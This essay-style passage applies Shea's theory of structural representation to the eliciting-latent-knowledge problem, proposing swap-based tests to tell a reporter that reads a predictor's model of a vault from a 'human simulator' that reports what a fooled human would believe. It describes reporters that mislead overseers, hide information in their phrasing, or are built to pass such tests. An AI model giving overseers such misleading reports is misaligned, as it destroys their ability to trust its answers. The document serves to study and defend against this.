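A predictor has to represent what leads to what, and the closest of Shea's examples is an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues. People moved among six boxes by pressing left or right, and each press won or lost them money. They never saw the layout and had to learn it from the results. Their choices suggested that they thought through sequences of moves in advance, but stopped considering any sequence that began with a large loss. For instance, pressing left from box 3 lost 70 pence, so people tended to overlook the sequence left, right, left, even though it would have gained them 50 pence overall, the best result available.

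This evidence shows that people use the relations among the boxes, but it does not show how the brain encodes them. Shea suggests that the brain state for one box might tend to trigger the states for the boxes reachable from it. The order of brain states would then mirror the causal order of the boxes, and planning would use this correspondence. Because the neural details are missing, Shea offers this as an account of how structural representation of causes could work.

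### The evidential test

Shea proposes a way to identify which correspondence a system uses that is easier to apply than the definition. For each candidate correspondence, the investigator considers how the system's chances of performing its task functions would change if the correspondence held more or less accurately on the occasions when the system relies on it. The best candidate is the one whose accuracy affects those chances most.

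Shea illustrates this with an experiment in which people learned about cartoon silhouettes of birds that varied in leg and neck length, then adjusted one bird until it matched a target. Brain scans found patterns of activity for the different birds, and the distance between two patterns corresponded to how different the birds were in legs and necks together. A rival hypothesis is that neural distance corresponds to leg length alone. If neural distance matched leg length more accurately, people would reach the target somewhat more efficiently, but they would gain more if it matched both dimensions more accurately. A closer match with the overall size of the picture would make almost no difference and might even make performance worse. The test therefore favours the correspondence with both dimensions.

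Shea warns that the test may give no answer, give several, or be of little practical use. It also may not select the most accurate correspondence. Prey animals often bolt at harmless noises, so the state that makes them bolt is a poor guide to whether a predator is near. But bolting saves the animal's life on the rare occasions when there is a predator, and the state's correspondence with predators has the most direct effect on whether the animal escapes.

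Shea's parallel test for correlations adds further caveats. A backup mechanism can keep performance up when a correlation weakens, which would hide the correlation's importance. Investigators also have to leave out artificial properties. The toy machine would do extremely well if *r* matched the condition that the machine is at a certain place and none of its components is misfiring, but this condition is a poor candidate for explaining how the machine came to work. Finally, the most relevant circumstances are those in which the behaviour became established, so how a system would perform in its present surroundings is good evidence only if they resemble the earlier ones.

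The test for correlations can also end in a tie, as Shea shows with ALCOVE, a small neural network that learns to sort objects into categories. Each unit in its middle layer responds to one object, so it could represent either that object or the object's category. If the network mistakes one object for another in the same category, it still gives the right answer. Making a unit a better guide to its object therefore improves performance no more than making it a better guide to the category. Because the test doesn't settle the question, Shea relies on explanation. He decides that the unit represents the object because this explains how the network gets from visual features to a category in stages.

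The test works in the workbench case because brightness is an imperfect guide to position. If brightness were a perfect guide, the test would not distinguish the two, although the explanation in terms of brightness would still be mediated. The training questions for a reporter produce a similar tie, because a variable that matched the diamond more accurately there would also match the human's belief more accurately. An investigator can break this tie by considering tampered cases, but then has to say what counts as success in them, which depends on the trained system's task functions.

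### Whether structure adds anything to correlation

A rat's movements shape which of its place cells activate one another, so co-activation between two cells is evidence that the corresponding places are close. One could argue that this correlation fixes the content and the structure is incidental. Shea accepts that most exploited structures also carry correlational information, but argues that using a relation for what it correlates with is different from using it to stand for another relation.

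For example, when both eyes focus on an object, their lines of sight converge more the closer it is. Suppose that one neuron's firing rate represents the angle of the left eye, another's represents the angle of the right eye, and the brain uses the difference between the two rates to guide a reaching hand. The brain is then using a relation between vehicles that is a good guide to the object's distance. But that relation represents the distance, not a relation between the two eye angles that the vehicles represent, so it is not a structural representation.

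One advantage of structural representation over correlation is that part of a structure can represent something without correlating with it. If a new cell joined the rat's network without responding to any place, its connections to the other cells could still make it represent one. Similarly, an unlabelled dot on a map refers to a town because of its position relative to the labelled dots. Shea also argues that a whole structure could be useful without correlating with anything. Activity in the brain sometimes settles into repeating cycles, and a cycle of ten steps might match ten stages in a plant's life by coincidence. An animal could still use the timing of the cycle to work out the timing of the stages.

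Such accidents are probably rare in trained networks, where structure and correlation usually develop together. The example of the new place cell is more relevant to the two reporters, because a variable's relations to the rest of a model might show whether it represents the diamond or a belief about the diamond, even when correlations cannot.

Shea also distinguishes relying on a fact from representing it, which limits which relations can help. A processing step from one vehicle to another may be useful only because of some fact about the world. For example, the visual system can combine signals about local colour and local motion to work out how a whole surface is moving, because certain patterns of colour indicate that patches belong to the same surface. O'Brien and Opie's theory would suggest that this computational structure resembles the world. Shea replies that the step does not represent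 the fact it relies on, because no vehicle carries that fact and other computations cannot draw on it.

This affects the proposal to compare dependencies inside a predictor with dependencies in the vault. A predictor's weights may make its variable for the footage depend on its variable for the diamond, just as the real footage depends on the real diamond. For Shea this is a computational step, and it does not represent the footage as depending on the diamond. He would count it as a structural representation only if some process used the relation between the variables, as the rat's planning uses co-activation to find a route.

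### Maps, detectors and plants

The distinction between using a relation and merely having one is also central to a dispute over whether structural representations differ from detectors. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that detectors, which he called receptors, are not really representations. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap does the same job as the handle on an ordinary one, and calling the sensor a representation of hands adds nothing to the explanation of how the tap works. Ramsey thought internal models were different, because a system could use them as stand-ins for the things they resembled.

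Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, replied that receptors "just are" structural representations. The metal strip in a thermostat and the heat-sensitive neurons of a fruit fly have many states, and relations among these states match relations among temperatures. A detector with two states has a very simple structure, but Morgan sees no reason why that should disqualify it. A dashboard oil light measures something just as a fuel gauge does, and differs only in making fewer distinctions.

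Morgan adds that structural representations have to meet the usual conditions for being detectors. Most organisms have an internal clock with a period of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps in step with the day. The clock mirrors the cycle of day and night, responds to it, and helps the organism to act at the right times. A species of Somalian cavefish that evolved in the dark has a clock with a period of 47 hours. It helps to regulate the fish's metabolism, but there is no outside cycle that it both responds to and guides behaviour towards, so it represents nothing on either a structural or a detector theory. Since plants have internal clocks too, Morgan concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental, and that explaining memory or imagination requires a richer notion.

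In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin accepts that receptors and structural representations overlap but draws a more negative conclusion. Facchin argues that some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of structural representation available. Receptors only pass on causes, as a gun's firing pin passes on the pull of the trigger, so Facchin concludes that structural representations do no more than that.

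Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, considers a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on, and that ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than ordinary background noise. "Fires 50 times faster than" then corresponds to "has a frequency 20,000 times higher than". On a loose definition, a correspondence counts if it explains how the system succeeds by using the vehicles, which here are the cell's two states. The cricket escapes because each state occurs in the right circumstances, so the cell qualifies.

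On a stricter definition, the correspondence must explain how the system succeeds by using the vehicles and the relation between them. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe uses the distances and connections between the dots, as well as the fact that each dot stands for a city. The cricket does not use the relation between its cell's two states. Artiga therefore thinks that Morgan and other critics are right about the loose definition, but that defenders of structural representation usually mean something stricter. Artiga also doubts that the stricter definitions do everything their defenders want, because the explanation may come mainly from the added conditions.

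Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the distinction in *Structural representations* (2017) by asking what would happen if someone disturbed the match. A thermostat's strip might take a shape at 33 degrees that is closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34. The order of the shapes would then no longer match the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat would still work as long as each shape put the furnace in the right state. By contrast, scrambling the co-activation of a rat's place cells should make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the damage.

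Scrambling the shapes would break an ordinary thermostat unless someone also rewired the switch, so O'Brien is right that the resemblance helps to explain why the ordinary device works. But a rewired thermostat could do the same job without the resemblance, because the furnace only needs the right response to one shape at a time. A rat that plans by running through sequences of cells has to use the relations among them. The rat therefore meets Shea's requirement, while the thermostat, like the bees, does not.

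Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer the objection that disturbing the rat's cells shows only that the cells matter, not that their match with the arena does. They suggest that an investigator could alter the map and the maze together, and the rat would take a different path but still find the food. Changing the cells alone also changes what the rat does, but whether it succeeds then depends on how well the cells still fit the maze. This is a thought experiment in their paper, but the same reasoning applies to networks whose internal states an investigator can alter directly.

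They also point to a difference in what controls behaviour. Someone who knows a route by heart responds to each landmark, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, while someone using satellite navigation in a strange city follows what happens inside the device. Internal models can likewise work through events before they happen, or events that never happen, although most real systems also need detectors to correct them. This describes a predictor well, since it has to work out the results of plans that the vault has not carried out.

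None of these replies shows that structural representations are found only in minds, and Morgan's plants are a good reason to think they are not. But the problem of the two reporters does not require a criterion that only minds meet. Developers still need to know which structure a predictor's processing uses, even if Facchin is right that the structure does not deserve to be called a representation.

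### The variable for "the diamond is there"

The dispute affects how to classify the simplest thing an investigator might look for, a single variable that is on when the diamond is on its pedestal and off otherwise. Under the loose definition, this variable is a structural representation for the same trivial reason as the cricket's cell. It isn't one under the stricter definition or Shea's, because its two values never occur together and no process compares them.

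A structural theory can still give the variable content as part of a larger model, like the unlabelled dot on a map. For example, the predictor might have variables for the rooms, the doors and the thief, and work out whether the thief can reach the pedestal by running through the rooms in sequence, as the rat runs through its place cells. A variable could then stand for the diamond's presence because of where it fits in that process. Whether a given predictor works like this is an empirical question. A network that computes future footage from past footage in a series of steps might predict very well yet contain little that Shea would count as structural.

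The alternative is to apply a tracking theory to the variable, on which it represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. Shea has such a theory too, and it also requires the correlation to play an unmediated role in explaining success. In the rat, correlation determines which place each cell stands for, while structure determines that co-activation stands for closeness. A predictor may also need both theories, since correlation alone doesn't settle whether the variable represents the diamond's presence or the human's belief in it.

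The reporter's "yes" or "no" has no more structure than the variable has. To tell the two reporters apart by structure, an investigator therefore has to trace the answer back to the model it comes from and find out which relations in that model the processing uses.

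## An exact test for direct reporting

The human simulator would pass the simplest test for tracing an answer back, which is to check whether the reporter reads the predictor's world-model variables. It reads the variable for the predicted camera image, and what a camera shows is as much a feature of the world as where a diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues give a version of this problem in computer code. Their world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability to every history of the grid that fits its observations. Humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. When someone asks whether such an object is at a certain place, the direct translator searches the histories for the pattern of cells that makes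 up the object. The human simulator calculates from the same histories the counts a human would see, then infers the objects from those counts.

A stricter rule would forbid the answer from depending on the camera at all, but direct translators would break it too, because the predictor estimates where the diamond is partly from earlier footage. And if someone asks what the camera will show, a direct translator should read the predicted image.

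Another option is to require the reporter to read the variable for the thing the question is about, but this only defines a direct translator without specifying how to find that variable. Matching structures alone can lead to the wrong variable. Christiano and colleagues consider an earlier proposal that matches an AI's model to a human's by how states follow one another. Suppose the vault is in state X, in which someone has tampered with the sensors so that they show what they would show in an ordinary state Y. The best match then maps X to Y, because this reproduces what happens in the human's model, and so the translation includes the human's mistake.

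### Three conditions

No single author states a test that avoids these failures, so the following one is a reconstruction. A reporter directly reports on a domain, such as the positions of things in the vault, if it meets three conditions:

1. The predictor has a set of internal states whose relations correspond to relations in that domain, and its processing uses those relations.
2. The reporter's answer depends systematically on those states. If an investigator replaces one of them with another, the answer changes to fit the new state.
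3. This dependence does not run through a structure that stands for the human's evidence and the human's inference from it.

The first condition comes from Shea's theory. It doesn't require a perfect match, since Shea allows an approximate correspondence to explain success. For example, a certain delay between the firing of two place cells might correspond to a distance of 1 centimetre, and that correspondence could still explain a rat's nearly optimal route if the places are only roughly that far apart. The second condition takes Shea's idea of systematic sensitivity and applies it to the reporter. It excludes a reporter that reacts to only one state in the set.

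The third condition is closest to Christiano and colleagues' proposal to penalise reporters for depending on late stages of the predictor's computation. That proposal used timing to infer which route the answer took, but timing proved unreliable. The third condition concerns what the intermediate structure stands for, however early the predictor computes it. A reporter passes in full only if it also has no second dependence that runs through the human's evidence.

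Christiano and colleagues had a related hope, based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts, perhaps a strong connection between two units. A simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues could not define such a "reason" exactly or say how training could use it. The second and third conditions cover only part of that idea, but an investigator can check them by changing one variable at a time.

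The human's inference can also show up in the answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a feature of the vault's actions that a person can notice but does not understand. When it is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and gives the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe. A human would give each event a 1% chance and, on seeing the diamond in the footage, would consider them equally good explanations. The simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and only a 0.5% chance of both. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. The negative correlation in the simulator's answers comes from a person's reasoning about the footage, not from anything in the vault.

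### Swapping one variable at a time

An investigator can find out which route an answer takes by intervening on the network. The method comes from research on causal abstraction, which studies when a network carries out a given algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method using a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z*.

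Suppose the network processes 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 4, 5 and 6 in another. In the first run, the investigator replaces the activity thought to carry the first sum (1 + 2 = 3) with the corresponding activity from the second run (4 + 5 = 9). If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. A probe might find the sum in activity that has no effect on the output, but a swap would reveal this.

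*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the run that supplies the value the source and the run that receives it the base. The network and the algorithm must give the same output for every pair of base and source. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes each hypothesis about how a system solves a task as an algorithm, which is a graph of input, inner and output nodes. An investigator can treat the two reporters as rival algorithms in this sense and work out in advance what each would do under a given swap. The reporters agree on every training question but differ on swaps.

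### Five positions and a looped camera

Suppose the diamond can be at any of five positions in a row, from 0 at the door to 4 at the back. The predictor has a state for each position and computes where the diamond could go next by moving from one state to a neighbouring one. The diamond starts at position 3. A thief loops the camera footage so that it keeps showing the diamond there, then moves the diamond to position 1. The predictor's position variable is now in the state for 1, while its image variable still has the diamond at 3. When asked how far the diamond is from the door, the direct translator answers 1 and the human simulator answers 3.

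For the source, the investigator uses an ordinary run in which the diamond is at 4 and the camera shows it there.

| Variable replaced | Position variable | Image variable | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Position only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Image only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Replacing the position changes only the translator's answer, and replacing the image changes only the simulator's. Replacing both makes the reporters agree, as they did in training.

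To check the third condition, the investigator has to change the position while holding fixed the image and any other evidence the human would see. In an ordinary interchange experiment, the network recomputes everything that comes after the swapped variable. In an untampered run, that includes the image, because the predictor works it out from the position. Suppose the diamond is at 2, the camera shows it there, and the investigator changes the position to 4. If the predictor recomputes the image, the image also changes to 4, and both reporters answer 4, even though the simulator's answer depends on the position only through the image.

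The correspondence also has to run in the right direction. As with the four rooms, the relation "next to" alone would also allow a reversed reading, in which the state for position 1 stands for position 3 and the translator's answer of 1 is wrong. But a diamond can leave the vault only through the door. A predictor that takes this into account has to treat the states at the two ends differently, which rules out the reversed reading.

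A reporter could answer the question about distance by looking up each state in a table of numbers. Only the predictor would then use the relations among the states. A comparison requires more of the reporter. Suppose an alarm is at position 2, and the question is whether the diamond is nearer the door than the alarm is. In the tampered run, the translator answers "yes" and the simulator answers "no". If the investigator puts in each of the five position states in turn, the translator answers "yes" for 0 and 1 and "no" for 2, 3 and 4. The simulator answers "no" every time, because the image still shows the diamond at 3. The translator's answers follow the order of the positions, which is the kind of systematic dependence that the second condition requires.

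### Weights on the diamond and the camera

A reporter can also rely partly on the diamond and partly on the camera. Let D be the predictor's variable for whether the diamond is present, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Let C be its variable for whether the camera shows a diamond. Suppose that the reporter's answer is

*a*D + *b*C,

where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". In training, D always equals C, so the answer is (*a* + *b*)D. It is correct on every training question as long as *a* + *b* = 1. The direct translator has weights (1, 0) and the human simulator has weights (0, 1), but infinitely many other pairs fit the training data equally well.

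| Weights (*a*, *b*) | D = 1, C = 1 | D = 0, C = 0 | D = 0, C = 1 | D = 1, C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one, the translator answers 0, the simulator answers 1, and the even mixture answers 0.5. In general, the answer in this case is *b*.

Training can easily produce mixtures in this model. If gradient descent reduces the squared error on the training questions, each step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount because D and C are always equal, so the difference between the weights never changes. A reporter that starts with both weights at zero ends up at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts with more weight on the camera keeps that bias. Adding training cases with D = 0 and C = 1 would determine the weights. Correct labels would force *b* to be 0, while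 labels from a human fooled by the camera would force it to be 1. Real networks have far more parameters, so this calculation doesn't predict what they will learn, but it does show that a reporter can answer every training question correctly without being a pure translator or a pure simulator.

The investigator can recover the weights by swapping values between runs. Suppose the diamond is present in the base run and the camera shows it, so the answer is *a* + *b* = 1. In the source run, the diamond is absent and the camera shows an empty pedestal. Replacing only D with its value from the source run lowers the answer to *b*, and replacing only C lowers it to *a*. Replacing both lowers it to 0 whatever the weights are.

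Both of these runs are ordinary, so the investigator doesn't need an example of tampering or a human's label for one. The swap creates the mismatch that the training data lacked, but inside the network. Real networks may not allow swaps this clean.

An investigator who looks only at the final "yes" or "no" can miss a mixture. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" whenever its number is above 0.5. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), it gives the translator's answer in all four cases in the table. But the answers can differ if D can also be a probability. Suppose the predictor assigns a 30% probability to the diamond being present and 100% to the camera showing it. The number is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so the reporter answers "yes", whereas a translator would answer "no". The investigator should therefore measure the number before the reporter turns it into a word.

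### Mixed reporters and degrees of directness

Some mixtures have no fixed weights. In Christiano and colleagues' example of a robber who rigs the camera first, the bad reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will believe it is. It gets every training question right because, in the training data, the two are always true together.

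Swaps on only one base run give misleading results for this reporter. When D and C are both 0, changing either to 1 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so each seems to have a weight of 1. When both are 1, changing either to 0 makes no difference, so each seems to have a weight of 0. The apparent weights add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the weights in a weighted sum would add up to 1. An investigator who swapped only D, and only when both variables started at 0, would mistake this reporter for a direct translator.

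A reporter might also use different methods for different questions. It might read the predictor's position variable when asked where the stone on the pedestal is, but work out what a person would conclude from the stone's appearance when asked whether it is genuine. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) allow for this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by treating a network as carrying out different algorithms on different inputs. They tested the approach on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after further training on two toy tasks. A combination of simple algorithms described the model more accurately than a single one, but they found a trade-off between how many inputs the algorithms covered and how accurately they described the network.

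The usual measure of accuracy is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This score needs careful interpretation when the algorithms often agree. Suppose an investigator uses swaps to produce the four combinations of D and C equally often and compares each reporter with the translator's algorithm. The human simulator scores 50%, because it matches the translator whenever D equals C. The even mixture also scores 50%. A reporter that translates on half of the questions and simulates on the other half scores 75%.

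The scores are clearer when the investigator counts only the swaps that make D and C different. The translator then scores 100%, the reporter that switches between methods scores 50%, and the simulator scores 0%. The even mixture also scores 0%, because 0.5 is never exactly the translator's answer. To distinguish the mixture from the simulator, the investigator also has to check how far the answer moves.

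Directness therefore varies both in how much weight a single answer gives to the fact in question, compared with the human's evidence, and in how many questions the reporter answers directly. A reporter that was direct on 99% of questions could still be a simulator on every question about tampering, so an overall score can hide important exceptions.

How the predictor represents the world can also limit how directly a reporter answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, which never refer to what individual people believe or want. A reporter attached to it might answer directly about the size of a crowd but have no existing structure to read for one person's wishes. The researchers think it should still be possible to translate the predictor's variables into facts about individuals, but this would require combining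 many of them, and the investigator would need to find that combination before testing for the first condition.

### From passing the test to being a direct translator

For the five positions, the argument from the test to a verdict about the reporter has three premises:

1. The predictor's five position states stand for the diamond's five possible positions, and its image variable stands for what the camera shows.
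2. The reporter's answer follows the position state when the image stays fixed, and does not change with the image when the position state stays fixed.
3. A reporter that answers a question by reading the predictor's variable for the fact in question is a direct translator for that question.

It follows that the reporter is a direct translator for questions about how far the diamond is from the door.

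The third premise is a definition. The second premise requires only facts about causation, so swaps can support it even if the investigator doesn't know what the variables mean. But the second premise also covers swaps nobody has tried, so a reporter built to defeat the test could still pass it.

The first premise needs a theory of content. Without one, the swaps show that the answer depends on one variable and not on another, but they don't show which variable stands for the diamond. If the investigator had the labels D and C the wrong way round, the weights (1, 0) would belong to a human simulator. Training couldn't correct this mistake, because the two variables always agree during training.

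*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a way to use swaps to train networks to have a chosen causal structure. Developers who knew which states stood for which positions could put in the state for position 4, hold the image at 3, and reward the reporter for answering 4. They would not need a human to label a tampered case. But if they had mistaken the image variable for the position variable, the same procedure would train a simulator.

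Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the same distinction between causation and content. Whether later processing is causally sensitive to an internal structure is a separate question from whether the system's success depends on how well that structure matches something outside the system. Answering the second question requires knowing the system's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, few people heard about it, and a language model still completed "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The answer would be wrong if the model's task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write.

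Williams suggests turning Shea's evidential test into an experiment on language models. An investigator would adjust a model's internal states to match one candidate structure more closely, then the other, and compare the effects on performance. This works only if the two structures differ somewhere. Facts about capitals probably differ from patterns in text, since people may mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than they mention Canberra, the capital, alongside it.

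A similar experiment could support the first premise for the predictor, whose task is to forecast footage. Suppose the thief's loop ends after an hour, and the camera then shows the diamond at position 1. If the investigator changes the position state from 1 to 3 during the loop, to match the looped footage, the predictor should wrongly forecast that the diamond will appear at 3 when the loop ends. Its success in such cases depends on the state matching the diamond's actual position, which is evidence that the state stands for that position. This evidence comes from the later footage, not from anyone's opinion about where the diamond was during the loop.

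If the loop never ends and nothing else the camera shows depends on where the diamond went, the predictor's forecasts would be equally good whichever position the state matched, so they provide no evidence of which it matches. On a theory like Shea's, the state could still stand for the diamond's position, because of what it does in cases where that position affects what the camera shows. But this assumes that the predictor uses the same state in the same way in both kinds of case.

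## Hard cases for the test

A swap on the looped-camera run distinguishes a reporter that reads the predictor's position variable from one that reads the predicted image. Training could also produce reporters that read neither, and several of these expose gaps in the three conditions.

### Reading the predictor's model of a person

People are part of the world that a predictor has to forecast. Suppose a guard watches the camera's screen and runs into the vault if the diamond seems to have moved. To forecast the footage, the predictor needs a variable for where the guard believes the diamond is. A reporter could answer questions about the diamond by reading that variable. This reporter would be a second-hand simulator, because it takes a human's conclusion from the predictor instead of working it out itself.

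Early discussions of the problem took seriously the possibility that a reporter would reuse the predictor's model of humans. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* warns that predicting human answers is a natural thing for an AI to learn, especially if its task already requires it to predict humans. *A problem and three ideas* compares a model of how a human will answer with a model of the true answer, and notes that they share almost all their computation. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that what humans think may also be easier to translate out of the predictor than the facts are. Christiano and colleagues think some reuse of the predictor's model of humans is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. They still concentrate on reporters that build their own model of humans, because blocking access to the predictor's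 model would not stop those reporters.

In the looped-camera run, the diamond is at position 1, but the image shows it at position 3, and the guard believes it is at position 3. Each row below changes one of these three positions to 4 and leaves the other two as they are.

| Variable replaced | Direct translator | Human simulator | Second-hand simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Position | 4 | 3 | 3 |
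| Image | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Guard's belief | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An investigator who checked only whether the answer depends on the image would pass the second-hand simulator, since its answer stays at 3. An investigator who checked only whether the reporter reads a world-model variable would also pass it, because a guard's belief is a feature of the world. The simulator can also seem to meet the first two conditions if the investigator mistakes the belief states for position states, because the guard's possible beliefs have the same order as the positions, the predictor's processing uses them, and the answer changes with them.

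The third condition was meant to exclude answers derived through a human's inference. But it applies only to the path from the chosen states to the answer, and here that path is a simple lookup. The inference from the image to the belief happens earlier, inside the predictor.

Extending the condition to everything earlier would exclude too much. Suppose the guard sees something suspicious and moves the diamond to the back of the vault. The diamond's position now depends on what the guard saw and concluded, so a direct translator's answer does too. A better condition is that changing the guard's evidence or belief doesn't change the answer when the position state is held fixed. The direct translator meets this condition, but the second-hand simulator doesn't. If the question is where the guard thinks the diamond is, reading the guard's belief is the direct way to answer.

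This version requires the investigator to tell position states from belief states. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk of finding a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" and suggest that its relations to other neurons might reveal what it represents. In the vault, changing the position state should change the predictor's forecast of what the camera will show when the loop ends, while changing the belief state should change its forecast of whether the guard runs in.

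### Using the predictor's state as a random seed

Some prize entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for being sensitive to the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample, a reporter that uses that state as a random seed. It works out which situations a human would consider possible, then picks one of them using the seed. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, so is this method.

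Suppose the vault's lights fail for a minute, and a person watching would think the diamond could be at position 2, 3 or 4. The investigator sets the position variable to each state from 0 to 4 in turn, and the reporter's answers are 3, 2, 4, 2 and 3. The variable causally affects the answer, so the reporter would pass a test that required only causal influence. It fails the second condition because its answers do not correspond to the states. It never gives 0 or 1, because a human would have ruled those positions out.

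This result is more convincing when there are more states. With two states and a yes-or-no question, there are only four ways to assign answers to states, so a reporter that picked one at random would match the translator a quarter of the time. With five states and five possible answers, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 assignments, and only one matches. Under a structural theory, the investigator examines a whole set of related states, which makes a lucky pass much less likely here.

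The random seed may also draw on parts of the predictor's state that have nothing to do with the diamond. Changing the temperature in another building could then change the answer. This suggests a stronger requirement than the one about human evidence. Once the investigator fixes the states for everything the question is about, changing the rest of the predictor's state should not change the answer.

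A test could also require similar states to produce similar answers. The Center considered a version of this idea using a series of robberies in which a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video in the tenth. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth robberies in almost the same way. A human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

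It is hard to decide which states are similar. If a predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can greatly change the world it describes. A structural account can define similarity by how the predictor processes its states instead of by distances between raw activations. In the five-position example, two states are neighbours because the predictor's processing moves from one to the other when it computes where the diamond could go next.

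A harder case is a reporter that systematically uses the predictor's states but encodes them in its answers. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. Guessing them would be hard if the answers came from a scrambled random seed. The Center replied that a reporter could pass on the information through its phrasing, or through its answers to questions on which humans have no firm opinion. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. But a consistent story can still leave many details open, especially when tampering is possible, and a reporter could encode information in those details.

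Suppose the footage leaves a person unable to rule out any of the five positions, and the reporter answers 4 for state 0, 3 for state 1, and so on down to 0 for state 4. The answers match the states one-to-one in reverse order, and the second AI could decode them. For the four rooms, structure alone could not always rule out a reversed reading. Here, what the questioner already understands by "position 4" can rule it out. The second condition must therefore require that the answer fit the new state when understood as the questioner would understand it.

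### Inventing an interpretation

A reporter could also start from the expected answer and look for an interpretation of the predictor that makes that answer true. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to a language's names and relations to its predicates. A sentence is true under an interpretation if the assigned objects stand in the assigned relation. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is true under some interpretation. The objects can be anything, as long as there are enough of them, so they could be the predictor's internal states.

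Suppose that during the loop the predictor has the diamond at position 1 and the thief at position 2. A person watching the footage would say that the diamond is at 3, that the thief is at 0, and that the diamond is further from the door than the thief. The reporter maps "position 3" to the state for 1, "position 0" to the state for 2, and "further from the door than" to a relation that holds between those two states in that order. Under this mapping, everything the person would say is true of the predictor's states. Newman's objection therefore applies to a trained system, because the reporter can use any relations that make the person's statements true.

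In ordinary translation, speakers of either language can object to a bad translation, but a reporter's training supplies corrections only from the human side. Asking more questions may not help much, because an interpretation that makes some sentences true also makes their logical consequences true. For example, if the training answers include "the diamond is at 3" and "nothing is in two places at once", the reporter will also correctly deny that the diamond is at 4, however strange its dictionary.

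Swapping states in the predictor can expose a reporter that invents a new interpretation for each run. When the position state is replaced, such a reporter changes its dictionary and still answers 3, so it fails the second condition. A developer could rule out this kind of reporter by requiring it to use the same dictionary in every run.

A fixed dictionary can still be wrong. For example, it might always pair "the diamond's position" with the guard's belief. The answers would then systematically follow a set of states, and only the first condition could show that they were the wrong states. To apply that condition, the investigator has to establish what the states stand for from the predictor's own processing before looking at the reporter's answers. Otherwise, the investigator could choose an interpretation of the states that makes the answers look correct.

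The predictor's processing gives less guidance when translation is complicated. Christiano and colleagues warn that if a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, a reporter can create the structure that investigators hope to find. They suggest checking whether interpretations of different parts of the predictor are consistent with each other, and judging which interpretation is least likely to have created the concept from scratch. They don't define either check, and think that a full definition would be a plausible solution to the whole problem. The same difficulty applies to the first condition, which requires the correspondence to belong to the predictor. As the mapping grows more elaborate, it becomes harder to tell how much of the structure came from the predictor rather than the mapping.

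### Working out the facts afresh

Some reporters could ignore the predictor's conclusions and use only its inputs, which in the vault example are the earlier footage and the planned actions. Christiano and colleagues noticed that penalising a reporter for using late stages of the predictor would encourage this, because the inputs come first. They therefore added a penalty on the reporter's own computation, so that repeating the predictor's work would incur a large penalty.

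*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* gives a reason to expect reporters that work out the answer rather than what a human would say. If the labels contain no mistakes, working out the answer is simpler, because predicting what a human would say adds a step without improving the score.

A fresh-inference reporter fails the second condition. Replacing position state 1 with state 4 doesn't change its answer, because it never reads the position state. It can still satisfy the third condition, since its reasoning need not resemble a human's or depend on a model of a human.

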